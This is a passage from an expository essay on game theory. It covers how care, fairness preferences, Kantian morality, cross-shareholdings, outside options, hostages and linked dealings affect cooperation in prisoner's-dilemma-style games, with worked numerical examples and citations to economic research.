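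If ab is 1 or more, the feedback never settles. Jamison gives the example of two people who each have a payoff of 1 and count the other's happiness double. As each responds to the other's happiness, their own rises from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. The equations still have a solution, but it puts each person's happiness at −1, which is absurd for two people who delight in each other. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) examines when interdependent happiness gives each person a single ranking of outcomes. For two people who wish each other well, the product of their weights must be below 1, so one may have a weight of 2 if the other's is below 1/2.

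Jamison's main altruist puts less weight on their own payoff than the altruist in these equations does. Their happiness is half their own payoff plus half the other person's happiness. When such an altruist meets an egoist, the two payoffs count equally, so α is effectively 1. When two of them meet, each has an effective α of only 0.5, because the partner's happiness depends partly on the other's happiness and so less on the partner's own payoff. It therefore takes less altruism to cooperate with an egoist than with a fellow altruist. In the running example, Jamison's altruist would let an egoist take 5, but two of these altruists could not sustain mutual cooperation, which needs an α of at least 2/3.

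A theorem about happiness of this kind sounds more promising. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, prove that in a certain class of games every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that it allows no Pareto improvement. The result holds whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both. It requires four things:

1. Each player's happiness depends only on that player's own action and on the others' happiness.
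2. It changes without jumps as the others' happiness changes.
3. For every combination of actions, exactly one set of happiness levels is consistent, and feedback shrinks extreme levels instead of amplifying them.
4. Condition 3 still holds if one fixes the happiness of any group of players. With two players, this adds nothing new.

Two friends choosing careers might meet these conditions. Each wants a career that suits them and wants the other to be happy, but neither minds what the other does for a living. If each picks the career they like best, no other pair of choices would make one friend better off without making the other worse off.

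The prisoner's dilemma is different because B's defection cuts A's payoff directly, whatever B feels about it. Ray and Vohra show that the game can be rewritten so that each player affects the other only through their own happiness, but this breaks condition 2 or condition 3. In the running example, A's happiness when cooperating would have to be 3 when B's is 3 and, because mutual defection is an equilibrium, at most 1 when B's is 1. If there are no jumps and feedback shrinks extreme levels, two cooperators' happiness must then also be consistent at some level at or below 1. Mutual cooperation would therefore have two possible values, 3 and this lower one, which breaks condition 3.

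Love therefore doesn't make every equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma efficient. In the second example with α = 0.5, two people who care about each other can be stuck in mutual defection, which is worth 3 to each, even though mutual cooperation would be worth 4.5.

### Reciprocity and fairness

A player with a fixed α cares about a cheat as much as about a friend. Many people don't. The economist Matthew Rabin proposed a model in 1993 in which players want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are not. A player maximises

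own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

Kindness depends on how much a player gives the other compared with what they could have given. In any prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has a kindness score of +1/2 and defecting has a score of −1/2. At mutual cooperation in the running example, each player gets 3 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 3.75. A player who defects instead gets 5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5.25, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. It would be one only if greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, were at most 1/2, as it would be if every payoff were a quarter as large. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, since nobody in this model gives up anything to help an unkind partner.

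Scaling all the payoffs equally doesn't change the choice of someone with a fixed α, because the thresholds are ratios of payoffs. In Rabin's model, however, two people who return each other's small favours may cheat each other when the same game is played for large sums. Jamison points out this dependence on the size of the payoffs, and also that Rabin's model covers only two players.

In David Levine's 1998 model, which Jamison also describes, care is partly reciprocal. Players put more weight on a partner's payoff if the partner is altruistic, and the weight can even be negative. Suppose a player's weight is three quarters their own altruism plus one quarter the partner's. Two players with an altruism of 0.8 then cooperate in the running example. If one of them meets a player with no altruism, the altruist's weight falls to 0.6 and the other player's is 0.2. The other player defects whatever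 the altruist does, because 0.2 is below 1/4. The altruist still cooperates, because 0.6 is above 1/4, and gets exploited, so partial reciprocity may not be enough to protect someone.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of *inequity aversion* is about gaps between payoffs. Players dislike having less than the other, which one can call envy, and having more, which one can call guilt:

own payoff − envy weight × shortfall − guilt weight × excess

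Defecting on a cooperator puts the player ahead by T − S. Hashidate calculates that the player resists defecting only if the guilt weight is at least (T − R)/(T − S), which is 2/5 in the running example and 1/4 in the second example. Such a player never cooperates with someone who is sure to defect, because cooperating would lower the player's own payoff and also leave the player behind the other.

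If both players feel enough guilt, either game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The more envious the players are, the more trust they need to cooperate. In the running example, a player with a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy cooperates if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. With an envy weight of 0.5, that threshold rises to 78 per cent, because a cheated player now suffers from envy as well as the low payoff.

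So in the running example, a dislike of unfairness protects a player from the exploitation that moderate unconditional care allows, but it doesn't stop the pair from defecting when each expects the other to defect. Players who dislike unfairness, however strongly, also need to trust each other to cooperate, whereas two players with care weights above 2/3 would cooperate even without that trust.

### Changing the standard of choice

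All of these models change what players want but still use Nash equilibrium. Berge equilibrium and Kantian equilibrium instead change the test for what counts as an equilibrium, and comparing them with models of care shows how much each one assumes.

Since a two-player Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the payoffs swapped, a swapped table is enough to find it. For the running example, this is

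| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| A defects | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both players, as it is in the second example. But a player who maximises only the partner's payoff behaves as if α were infinite, because they give their own payoff no weight.

That becomes a problem when the helper loses more than the other person gains. Suppose that each of two people can give up 3 to give the other 2. If neither helps, both end up with 0. In a Berge equilibrium both help, because that is best for the other person, and each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. Mutual help is worse than none, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and the Nash equilibrium, in which neither helps, is the sensible outcome. An ordinary altruist with an α below 3/2 would also decline to help. Berge play is therefore a good rule for two parties only when they already know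 that the recipient gains more from help than the helper loses.

In Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, each player picks the action they would want both to take, which avoids this mistake. Kantian players cooperate in both examples but keep their money when helping costs 3 and gives the other player 2.

The answer isn't always full cooperation. If T were 8 instead of 5 in the running example, a pair would earn more in total when one exploited the other than when both cooperated. The best common plan would then be for each to cooperate with probability 3/4, which earns each an average of 3.25. "The same action" is harder to define when people's situations differ. Roemer handles this by asking whether anyone would want everybody to scale their effort up or down by the same percentage. If several people fish in one lake, for example, each asks whether they would prefer all of them to fish 10 per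 cent less.

A Kantian player takes no account of what the partner will really do. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who derived their formula by asking which preferences would survive evolution, let people be partly Kantian. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, a player with moral weight κ maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The π(x, x) term is what the player would get if the partner acted the same way. A player with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 is fully Kantian. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player cooperates with a cooperator if κ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and with a defector if κ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

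The table gives the smallest weight at which each kind of player cooperates:

| | Running example, partner cooperates | Running example, partner defects | Second example, partner cooperates | Second example, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care (α) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Guilt | 0.40 | never | 0.25 | never |
| Morality (κ) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The moral threshold against a cooperator has the same formula as the patience needed under grim, and for a similar reason. A patient player weighs T now from cheating against P in later rounds, while a moral player weighs the T from cheating against the P that both would get if both cheated. The patient player would actually receive P after cheating, but the moral player only imagines it, so a selfish partner can take advantage of the moral player. In the running example, someone with a κ above 1/3 cooperates even with a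 known defector.

We can't tell from everyday favours whether a person is caring or moral in this sense, because both kinds of player help if their weight is at least c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the other person gains. They can differ when help is wasteful, meaning that c is greater than b. Someone with an α of 2 would give up 3 so that a friend gains 2, but a moral player wouldn't, whatever their κ, because both would lose if both did it.

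## What care does inside a repeated relationship

People who care about each other usually expect to meet again, so they may cooperate both because they care and because cheating could bring retaliation later. Care can weaken the second reason, because it makes a player less tempted to cheat but can also make the partner less willing to retaliate.

### How care changes the patience required

Suppose A and B both have a care weight of α and both follow grim, defecting for ever once either has defected. Mutual cooperation is then worth (1 + α)R to A in every round. Cheating is worth T + αS once, followed by (1 + α)P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

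(1 + α)R ≥ (1 − δ)(T + αS) + δ(1 + α)P

which rearranges to

δ ≥ [(T − R) − α(R − S)] / [(T − P) − α(P − S)]

*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) derives this condition. In the running example, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation is (2 − 3α)/(4 − α), which falls from 0.50 at α = 0 to 0.33 at α = 1/4. A selfish player who cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. A player with α = 1/4 gains only 1.25 and then loses 2.5 per round, because that player also gives weight to the partner's losses.

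The calculation so far, in which care only helps, assumes that B will carry out the threat. Above α = 1/4, B would rather cooperate with a defector than defect too, so permanent mutual defection is no longer a credible threat. Once α reaches 2/3, mutual cooperation needs no threat. Between 1/4 and 2/3, grim can't sustain cooperation, however patient the players are. Alger and Weibull show this with payoffs twice those of the running example. At δ = 0.6, two selfish players could cooperate by following grim, but two players with α = 0.5 could not.

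This gap exists only when greed exceeds fear. In the second example, cooperation needs no threat once α reaches 1/3, and the threat to defect forever stays credible until α = 1, so more care always helps.

Moral players, who give some weight to what would happen if both players acted alike, face a similar gap. In the running example, they can credibly threaten permanent defection only if their moral weight κ is at most 1/3, and they cooperate without threats only if κ is at least 1/2. Alger and Weibull's formulas imply the opposite of their claim that moral players avoid the gap when greed exceeds fear.

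### Other ways to respond to a cheat

Alger and Weibull consider only grim trigger. In the running example, a pair with α between 1/4 and 2/3 could instead respond to a defection by playing either of two other equilibria of the single round, and the same comparison shows how patient the players must be in each case.

They could fall back on the equilibrium in which both randomise. Each then cooperates with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α), and the patience required is

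δ ≥ (1 + α)/(4 − α)

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises with α, the weight each player gives the other's payoff. It goes from 0.33 at α = 1/4 to almost 0.50 when α is just below 2/3. The more the players care, the more often they cooperate even after a breakdown, so a player who cheats has less to lose. At α = 0.6, cheating raises a player's payoff by only 0.2, but the breakdown then lowers it by only 0.225 per round.

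Alternatively, the cheat could cooperate from then on while the other player defects. The cheat accepts this because α is above 1/4. The arrangement is worth 5α per round to the cheat, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ (2 − 3α)/(5 − 5α)

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation keeps falling as players care more about each other, from 0.33 at α = 1/4 to zero at α = 2/3. The punishment used here is the harshest possible, since a player can always get at least 5α by cooperating.

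| Care weight α | Running example: both defect for ever | Running example: both randomise | Running example: only the cheat cooperates | Second example: both defect for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | – | – | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | not credible | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.50 | not credible | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | not credible | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0 |
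| 2/3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are the lowest δ that sustains mutual cooperation, and 0 means that the players need no threat.

Care can therefore help or hurt at the same α, depending on what the pair would do after a betrayal. The harshest punishment looks best in the table, but it gives each player a reason to pass off a misunderstanding as a betrayal. The wronged player then gets 5 per round instead of 3, and prefers this even after counting the partner's loss. Under grim, neither player has that incentive, because a breakdown hurts both.

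### When a little care is enough to do harm

Weak care changes what people do when they can help a little, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where they must help fully or not at all. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruism doesn't reliably make families better off, partly because altruists may be very reluctant to punish betrayal.

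Alger and Weibull restate their example with numbers. Two players each own a different good and decide what share of it to keep. A player's payoff is the product of the share kept and the share received, raised to the power 1/4, so neither good is worth anything without the other. If each keeps half, each gets a payoff of 0.71. In a single round, selfish players keep as much as the rules allow, 99 per cent, and get 0.32 each. Players with α = 1/9 keep 90 per cent and get 0.55 each.

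If the punishment for cheating is a permanent return to single-round play, selfish players need a δ of about 0.25 to keep sharing equally. Players with a care weight of α = 1/9 need about 0.33, and those with α = 0.5 need 0.39. (Alger and Weibull say that an α of 1/9 raises the requirement by 40 per cent, but their formula gives about a third.) The requirement rises because an α of 1/9 cuts the gain from cheating by about a third but the loss from a breakdown by more than half.

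Care makes full cooperation harder to sustain in this game, but it gives players higher payoffs when full cooperation fails. Whether the caring pair is worse off therefore depends on how patient the players are. At δ = 0.3, the selfish players can sustain equal shares and get 0.71 each, while the caring players (α = 1/9) get only 0.55. At δ = 0.2, neither pair can sustain equal shares, and the caring players still get 0.55 each, while the selfish players get only 0.32.

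Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, find a similar conflict without any repetition. In their model, members of a group contribute to a shared project and can then give up some of their own payoff to punish those who gave little. They punish out of anger at low contributors, and altruism, or general goodwill, weakens that anger. With a reciprocity weight of 0.8 and no altruism, members punish anyone who contributes less than half of what they could. Raising the altruism weight to 0.4 lowers that threshold to a quarter. Over a middle range of altruism, people contribute just enough to escape punishment, so contributions fall as altruism rises. At higher levels, people contribute more than this minimum, and contributions rise with altruism again.

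The evidence for this reluctance to punish is modest. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. In another study, Russian adults who contributed more punished low contributors less.

### When only one side cares

Suppose A has a care weight of 0.5 and B is selfish. If A does what seems best in each round of the running example without considering later rounds, B can exploit A and collect 5 in every round, so B has no reason to cooperate, however patient B is.

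A can do better by looking further ahead. Suppose A responds to cheating by defecting for two rounds, after which both cooperate again. If A gives in early, B keeps defecting until A has defected for two rounds in a row. Giving in earns A 2.5 instead of 1.5 in that round, but it delays the return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 4.5 per round to A. A prefers to keep defecting if δ is at least 0.58. B gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the threat deters B if δ is at least 0.62.

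A caring player A can therefore credibly punish B for cheating, even with a care weight at which a threat of permanent defection would not be credible. But A must believe that giving in will prolong the cheating, and must value later rounds enough to accept B's losses now.

A related problem is that people can exploit a helper who can't bear to see them go without. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma, and his 1975 essay of that name treats many social problems as results of modern compassion.

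For example, suppose a mother has 12 and her selfish adult daughter has no money but could take a job that pays 6. The mother gives her daughter money until they have equal amounts, so each ends up with 9 if the daughter works and 6 if she doesn't. The daughter dislikes the job enough that she would take it to triple her money but not to increase it by half, so she stays at home. If her mother had instead given her 3 at the start and refused to give more, working would have raised the daughter's money from 3 to 9, and she would have taken the job.

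That solution requires the mother to keep her word when her daughter has only 3 and she herself has 9. ProMarket lists "strategic courage" among the themes of Buchanan's essay, and here it would mean withholding a gift the mother wants to give. That becomes harder the more she cares. Two people who care about each other can face the same problem. Alger and Weibull describe people who save too little for old age because each expects the other to help, although both would be better off if they could commit to not helping each other.

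Some economists deny that this is a failure. According to *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective*, the outcome is Pareto efficient once the Samaritan is altruistic enough, so there is no dilemma. But Pareto efficiency guarantees little. In the running example, B's exploitation of A is also Pareto efficient, even though A, with α = 0.5, would much prefer mutual cooperation.

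### When generosity does the work of punishment

One-sided care can also have the opposite effect. In 1974 the economist Gary Becker proposed the *rotten kid theorem*, which holds that if a caring head of a household gives money to every other member, even selfish members will act to maximise the family's total income. Bergstrom (2005) sets out the argument in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*. The members first choose actions that determine what each of them earns. The head then divides the total, giving each member more when there is more to divide. A selfish child who foresees this gains by making the total as large as possible.

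Under these conditions, cooperation is easy to achieve in the running example. Suppose A has savings of 20 and, after the round, gives B enough to leave them with equal amounts. If both cooperate, they have 26 in total and end up with 13 each. If B defects while A cooperates, they have 25 and end up with 12.5 each. B therefore cooperates, even though B is selfish and they play only once. A doesn't need to threaten B, because B's share shrinks when B makes the pair poorer.

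The result requires A to be rich enough that A gives B money whatever B does. Without the savings, B would have 5 after defecting and A would have nothing to give, so B would defect. A's care must also differ from a fixed α below 1, because someone with that weight always values money more when they keep it, and so would never give it away. Becker's head of household gives because an extra unit does more good for someone who has less.

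The Rotten Kid Theorem can also fail when children care about their activities as well as their money, as Bergstrom showed in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989). The daughter who turned down the job is an example. Her idleness lowers the family's income, but it also leaves her poorer, so each unit from her mother helps her more, and her mother gives her more.

Bergstrom's general condition is that each child's happiness must have the form

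common factor × child's money + a term for activities

where the common factor is the same for every child. Both the factor and the last term may depend on what everyone in the family does. Under this condition, no child can make money more valuable to themselves than to a brother or sister. Bergstrom's later survey adds that the theorem also fails when people can choose between spending now and saving for later, and when a family faces all-or-nothing choices such as whether to move.

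The order of moves also matters. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, compares a caring party who acts first with one who acts last. The caring party gets the outcome they want by acting first if the selfish party's action affects only the selfish party, as with the daughter's job. They get it by acting last if the selfish party can't change how much it costs to make the selfish party better off, as when B's choice affects only how much money there is. Dijkstra credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with first seeing that Becker's theorem requires the parent to act last. Hirshleifer's example was King Lear, who gave his daughters everything and then had nothing left to reward them with.

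### What will the caring side do about a cheat?

Whether care will hold a relationship with a selfish partner together depends partly on how many rounds A will defect after a betrayal before forgiving. In the running example, if the partner expects A to defect forever, they will cooperate when δ is at least 0.50. The threshold rises to 0.54 if A will forgive after three rounds, and to 0.62 if A will forgive after two. If A will forgive after one round, no δ below 1 is enough, because the partner gains 2 now by cheating and loses only 2 later.

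The caring side's past actions are better evidence of what they will do than their threats are. A father who has said three times that he is making his last payment towards his son's gambling debts, and has paid again each time, has shown that he won't withhold money for even one round. If the son cares only about money, he has no reason to stop gambling, however much he values the future and however sincere his father is this time.

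## How strongly linked interests hold two parties together

One party may own a share of the other's payoff, or stand to lose something if the relationship ends. An outsider can often work out the strength of these linked interests from contracts, accounts and the size of that loss, whereas care is hard to verify.

### A share in the other's payoff

Suppose A and B each hand over a share s of what they earn. A then receives

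(1 − s) × A's payoff + s × B's payoff

Dividing by 1 − s doesn't change which choice A prefers, and it gives A's payoff plus s/(1 − s) times B's. A selfish player with a stake of s therefore makes the same choices as someone with a care weight of

α = s/(1 − s)

In the running example, cooperation becomes dominant at α = 2/3, which corresponds to s = 0.4. With that stake on both sides, the players receive:

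| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

At a stake of 0.4, A no longer gains by defecting on a cooperator, and at any larger stake A loses by doing so. A stake between 0.2 and 0.4 turns the game into Chicken, as moderate care does. In the second example, a stake of 0.25 is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one until the stake reaches 0.5.

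An auditor can check a stake and a court can enforce it, unlike care. But the owner can sell the stake, and issuing new shares can shrink it. If A holds 40 of B's 100 shares and B issues 33 more to other people, A's stake falls from 40 to 30 per cent. A can also hedge, for instance with a bet that pays out when B does badly. A then remains on the share register but no longer minds if B loses money.

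The stake must also belong to whoever makes the decision. If A is a firm, the weight it gives to B's profit depends on how much A's controlling owner holds in B relative to A. An owner with 60 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B gives B's profit a weight of 1/3. If she sells half her shares in A and keeps control, the weight rises to 2/3, although she has bought nothing in B. For example, Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006) report in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* that the carmaker Ford cut its holding in the car rental firm Hertz from 55 to 49 per cent shortly after buying shares in Hertz's rival Budget.

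### The smallest share that works

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a group must share before everyone prefers to cooperate. Its measure, the self-interest level, is the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep while cooperation is still dominant. In the running example it is 0.6, since each player must give away 0.4. In the paper's own example, where T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it is 3/4.

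Larger groups may have to share much more. Suppose defecting gains a player 1, while cooperating gives the others 3 in total, divided equally among them. If all n players exchange equal shares, each can keep at most

3/(3 + n − 1)

That is 3/4 for two players, 3/5 for three and 1/3 for seven. The fraction falls as players are added because each player still needs to give every other player's payoff a third of the weight they give their own.

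This loss can be avoided in some group structures. If the players form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, each can keep 3/4 of its payoff, however large the ring is, by giving the rest to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it. Sharing equally with everyone would waste most of what a player gives away on players who can't affect it.

These contracts require a common currency and a way to bind the players. They may also seem unfair. Willis and colleagues consider a pair in which one player's payoffs are three times the other's, so mutual cooperation gives one player 9 and the other 3. A contract that lets each keep as much as possible leaves both with 6. The first player still gets more than the 3 from mutual defection, but may object to giving up a third of the 9. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign.

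*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to games too complicated to solve by hand, using AI agents that learn by trial and error. In one game, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and not at all once it is bare. Agents trained only on their own rewards stripped the patches. The researchers then made the agents share more and more of their rewards. The average total harvest was 295 when each agent kept 33 per cent of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29 per cent. Agents that kept 29 per cent gave about 12 per cent to each of the others, which corresponds to a care weight of 0.4.

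In a second game, apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, and the agents could keep about 25 per cent of the apples they picked. One agent came to clean full time, picking no apples and receiving only its share of everyone else's.

Sharing rewards didn't help in a third game, in which agents chose between mushrooms that rewarded only the eater and mushrooms that rewarded everyone. Even a selfish agent did better in the long run by eating the second kind, because that made more of them grow. Agents that failed to cooperate hadn't learned this, and a larger stake in each other's rewards can't fix that.

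The estimates are for agents that start out selfish. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had never met others, the agents learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own rewards. Breaking a habit of defection may therefore take a larger stake in others' rewards than preventing the habit.

### When rivals own shares in each other

Like care, a stake in a repeated game makes cheating less tempting but can also soften the punishment for it. In the running example, the threat of permanent defection is not credible once the stake exceeds 0.2, but cooperation still depends on threats until the stake reaches 0.4.

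Economists have studied these effects in rival firms that own shares in each other. Cooperation here means tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, at their customers' expense. David Malueg showed in 1992 that shareholdings can make collusion either easier or harder to sustain when firms compete by choosing how much to produce. *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion* (de Haas and Paha, 2020) explains why. A firm that cheats reduces the dividend its owner receives from the rival, which discourages cheating. But firms with shares in each other also compete less fiercely after collusion breaks down, which weakens the punishment for cheating.

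The second effect disappears in the case Gilo and colleagues study, where firms sell identical products and compete on price. Once collusion breaks down, the firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit, whoever owns the shares. Suppose two firms can share a monopoly profit of 100. Each gets 50 per round by colluding, or 100 once by undercutting the other and then nothing, so collusion requires δ ≥ 1/2. If each firm owns 25 per cent of the other, the controlling owner of a firm that undercuts gets only 80, and the other firm's controlling owner gets 20. Collusion then requires only δ ≥ 1 − 50/80 = 0.375.

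Each firm must hold a stake in the other for this to work. If only one does, the other is as tempted as before and the requirement stays at 1/2. In this model, a one-way holding, such as the roughly 7 per cent of Apple's non-voting shares that Microsoft bought in 1997, would not make two otherwise identical firms more likely to collude.

Adding stakes can even weaken cooperation. If the owner of firm 1 personally holds shares in firm 2, and firm 2 then buys shares in firm 1, firm 2 receives part of whatever firm 1 gains by cheating. Some of that goes back to firm 1's owner, who then has more reason to cheat. De Haas and Paha add that a rival's stake in a firm can weaken that firm's incentive to collude, because the rival will compete less fiercely if collusion breaks down.

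An experiment supports the simpler prediction. In *An experiment on partial cross-ownership in oligopolistic markets* (Benndorf and Odenkirchen, 2021), participants ran firms that sold identical products and competed on price. When the same participants met repeatedly, they colluded more if their firms held shares in each other. In this kind of market, shareholdings don't soften the punishment, so we can infer little from the result about the kind Malueg studied.

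### What each could get elsewhere

Two parties can also depend on each other without owning any part of each other's payoff. Suppose that B ends the relationship if A cheats, and that A then gets v per round elsewhere. The threshold for grim applies, with v in place of P, so A cooperates if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − v)

| Outside option v | Patience needed, running example | Patience needed, second example |
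|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At v = 3, A can replace B without losing anything, and no δ below 1 deters A from cheating. At v = 2.5, A still needs B in the ordinary sense, since leaving would lower A's payoff by 0.5 in every round. But in the running example, that loss deters cheating only if A's δ is at least 0.80. Two parties may therefore fail to cooperate even when they are better off together.

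Time spent looking for a new partner also adds to what A loses by defecting. If A would get 1 per round for two rounds and then find a partner as good as B, A needs a δ of at least 0.62 to keep cooperating, the same as if B forgave A after two rounds of defection.

Two parties depend on each other when both have poor outside options. If only one does, the other is more likely to cheat. Suppose both have a δ of 0.7 in the running example, but A would get 1 elsewhere and B would get 2.5. A will cooperate because it needs a δ of only 0.50, but B needs at least 0.80 and will cheat. The same imbalance could arise between people and AI systems if the systems came to need people less.

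One-sided dependence also affects the terms on which a relationship survives. Suppose both have a δ of 0.9, and B insists on defecting in every other round while A always cooperates, which leaves A with about 1.5 per round. A is better off accepting this if it can get only 1 elsewhere, but if it could get 2, it would leave unless B offered more. A good outside option therefore makes a party harder to exploit, though also less reliable.

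### Hold-up and hostages

People can also make themselves dependent. Suppose a supplier could spend 6 on a mould that fits only one customer's product, and the parts made with it would be worth 10 to that customer. Together they would gain 4. But once the supplier has paid for the mould, the customer can reopen the negotiation. The supplier can't use the mould for anyone else, so if they split the 10 equally, the supplier gets 5 and loses 1. A supplier who foresees this doesn't buy the mould, so neither of them gets any of the gain.

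Economists call this *hold-up*. A contract that fixed the price in advance would prevent it, but contracts can't cover every future dispute. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) presents the theory of such incomplete contracts. One remedy is for the customer to own the mould, so that the supplier has nothing to lose.

In the running example, an investment like this might lower A's outside option from 2.5 to 1. The patience A needs would then fall from 0.80 to 0.50, so B could trust A more. But A would also accept the average of 1.5, which it would have refused before investing. It is therefore safer if both sides invest. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observes that commitments and threats both tend to involve irreversible, specialised investments. He distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal and meant to protect a relationship, from threats, which are one-sided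 attempts to gain an advantage.

A hostage, as in Williamson's subtitle "Using Hostages to Support Exchange", is anything valuable that a party will lose if it cheats, such as a deposit. In a single round of the running example, a deposit of h lowers the payoff from defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 5 − h, and the payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 1 − h. If h is 2 or more, cooperating yields at least as much as defecting, whatever the other party does. In general, the deposit must be at least as large as the larger of greed and fear.

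The second example also needs a deposit of 2, but there fear determines the amount. If each player deposits only 1.5, each player in the running example does the opposite of what the other does. In the second example, each does the same as the other, so two players who trust each other can cooperate with the smaller deposit.

The effect of a deposit depends on who receives it if it is forfeited. If each player deposits 2 and a cheat's deposit goes to the other player, the victim gets 2 instead of 0, and the payoffs in the running example match those in the table for a stake of 0.4. But B could then gain 2 by falsely accusing A of cheating, so someone else has to decide whether A cheated. If nobody receives the deposit, B has no reason to lie, but may also have no reason to carry out the threat of forfeiture. A hostage therefore works best when it is worth a lot to the party that gives it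 and little to the party that holds it, and a third person enforces the terms.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* examines these arrangements in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. A hostage can make the second player trustworthy, which makes it sensible for the first to trust them. The survey also considers what hostages reveal. Offering one is some evidence of good intentions, because someone who plans to cheat expects to lose it. Offering a small one is weaker evidence, because a cheat might be willing to lose it.

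### Linking several games

When two parties deal with each other in several matters, each can threaten to end cooperation in all of them if the other cheats in one. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) study firms that compete in several markets and work out when such links help them collude.

Suppose A and B have a δ of 0.6 and play the running example alongside a harder game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Cheating gains 2 in either game. In the running example, the punishment takes away 2 in every later round. That loss is worth 3 today, which exceeds the gain by 1, so cooperation holds. In the harder game, the punishment takes away only 1 per round. That loss is worth 1.5 today, which is 0.5 less than the gain, so cooperation fails. If cheating in either game ends cooperation in both, a cheat does best by cheating in both at once. That gains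 4 but loses 4.5, so cooperation holds in both games.

Linking two copies of the running example doesn't make cooperation easier to sustain, because it doubles both the gain from cheating and the loss, leaving the threshold at 1/2. Linking the running example to the second example doesn't help either, because they have the same threshold under grim. A link helps only if one game has more deterrence than it needs and the other has too little. The number of dealings two parties have is therefore a poor measure of how closely they are tied. Linking also creates a risk that a mistake in one game will end cooperation in all of them.

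Identical games can still be worth linking if each extra unit of income matters less than the one before. Spagnolo (1999) argues in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* that taxes, managers' pay and difficulties in raising money make this true of many firms. Suppose a player values a total income of x per round at √x and plays two copies of the running example. If the games are separate, the player can cheat in one and keep the steady income from the other, and a δ of 0.46 is needed to deter this. If the games are linked, cheating in either one loses the steady income from both, so a player who cheats at all will cheat in both. The second gain is worth less to the player than the first, so a δ of 0.41 is enough to deter cheating.

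### Ties that neither side can sell

Biologists and anthropologists study stakes that arise without being bought. The biologist Gilbert Roberts argued in 2005 that an animal can benefit from helping another whose survival it depends on, such as a group member that helps watch for predators. If the helper's stake in the other is s, the helper gains when s times the benefit to the other is greater than the cost to itself. The same rule applies to a care weight, but here the animal need not have feelings about the other or expect help in return.

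In 2018, Athena Aktipis and colleagues called this *fitness interdependence*, the degree to which organisms affect each other's success in passing on their genes. It can be positive, as between parents who raise a child together, or negative, as between rivals for the same territory. Negative interdependence makes cheating more attractive because each party gains from the other's loss.

An experiment by Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox, published in 2006, shows what can happen when such a tie changes. They worked with jellyfish that shelter algae in return for food. In some lines, the algae could pass only from a jellyfish to its own offspring, so they did well only if their host reproduced. In others, the algae had to leave their host and infect unrelated jellyfish. These algae evolved to multiply and spread faster, and did more harm to their hosts. Both groups of algae still needed a host to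 live in, but the second group didn't depend on any particular one.

### What does each lose if the tie is cut, and can either change that?

The first half of this question needs a separate answer for each party, in the same units as the gain from cheating. If a cheat forfeits a deposit of h and then gets v per round elsewhere, cooperation requires

h + δ(R − v)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Suppose a manufacturer and its supplier deal with each other monthly, with the running example's payoffs. Each has a δ of 0.7, an outside option of 2 and no deposit. Either would lose 2.33 if the relationship ended, which is more than the 2 it could gain by cheating, so both cooperate.

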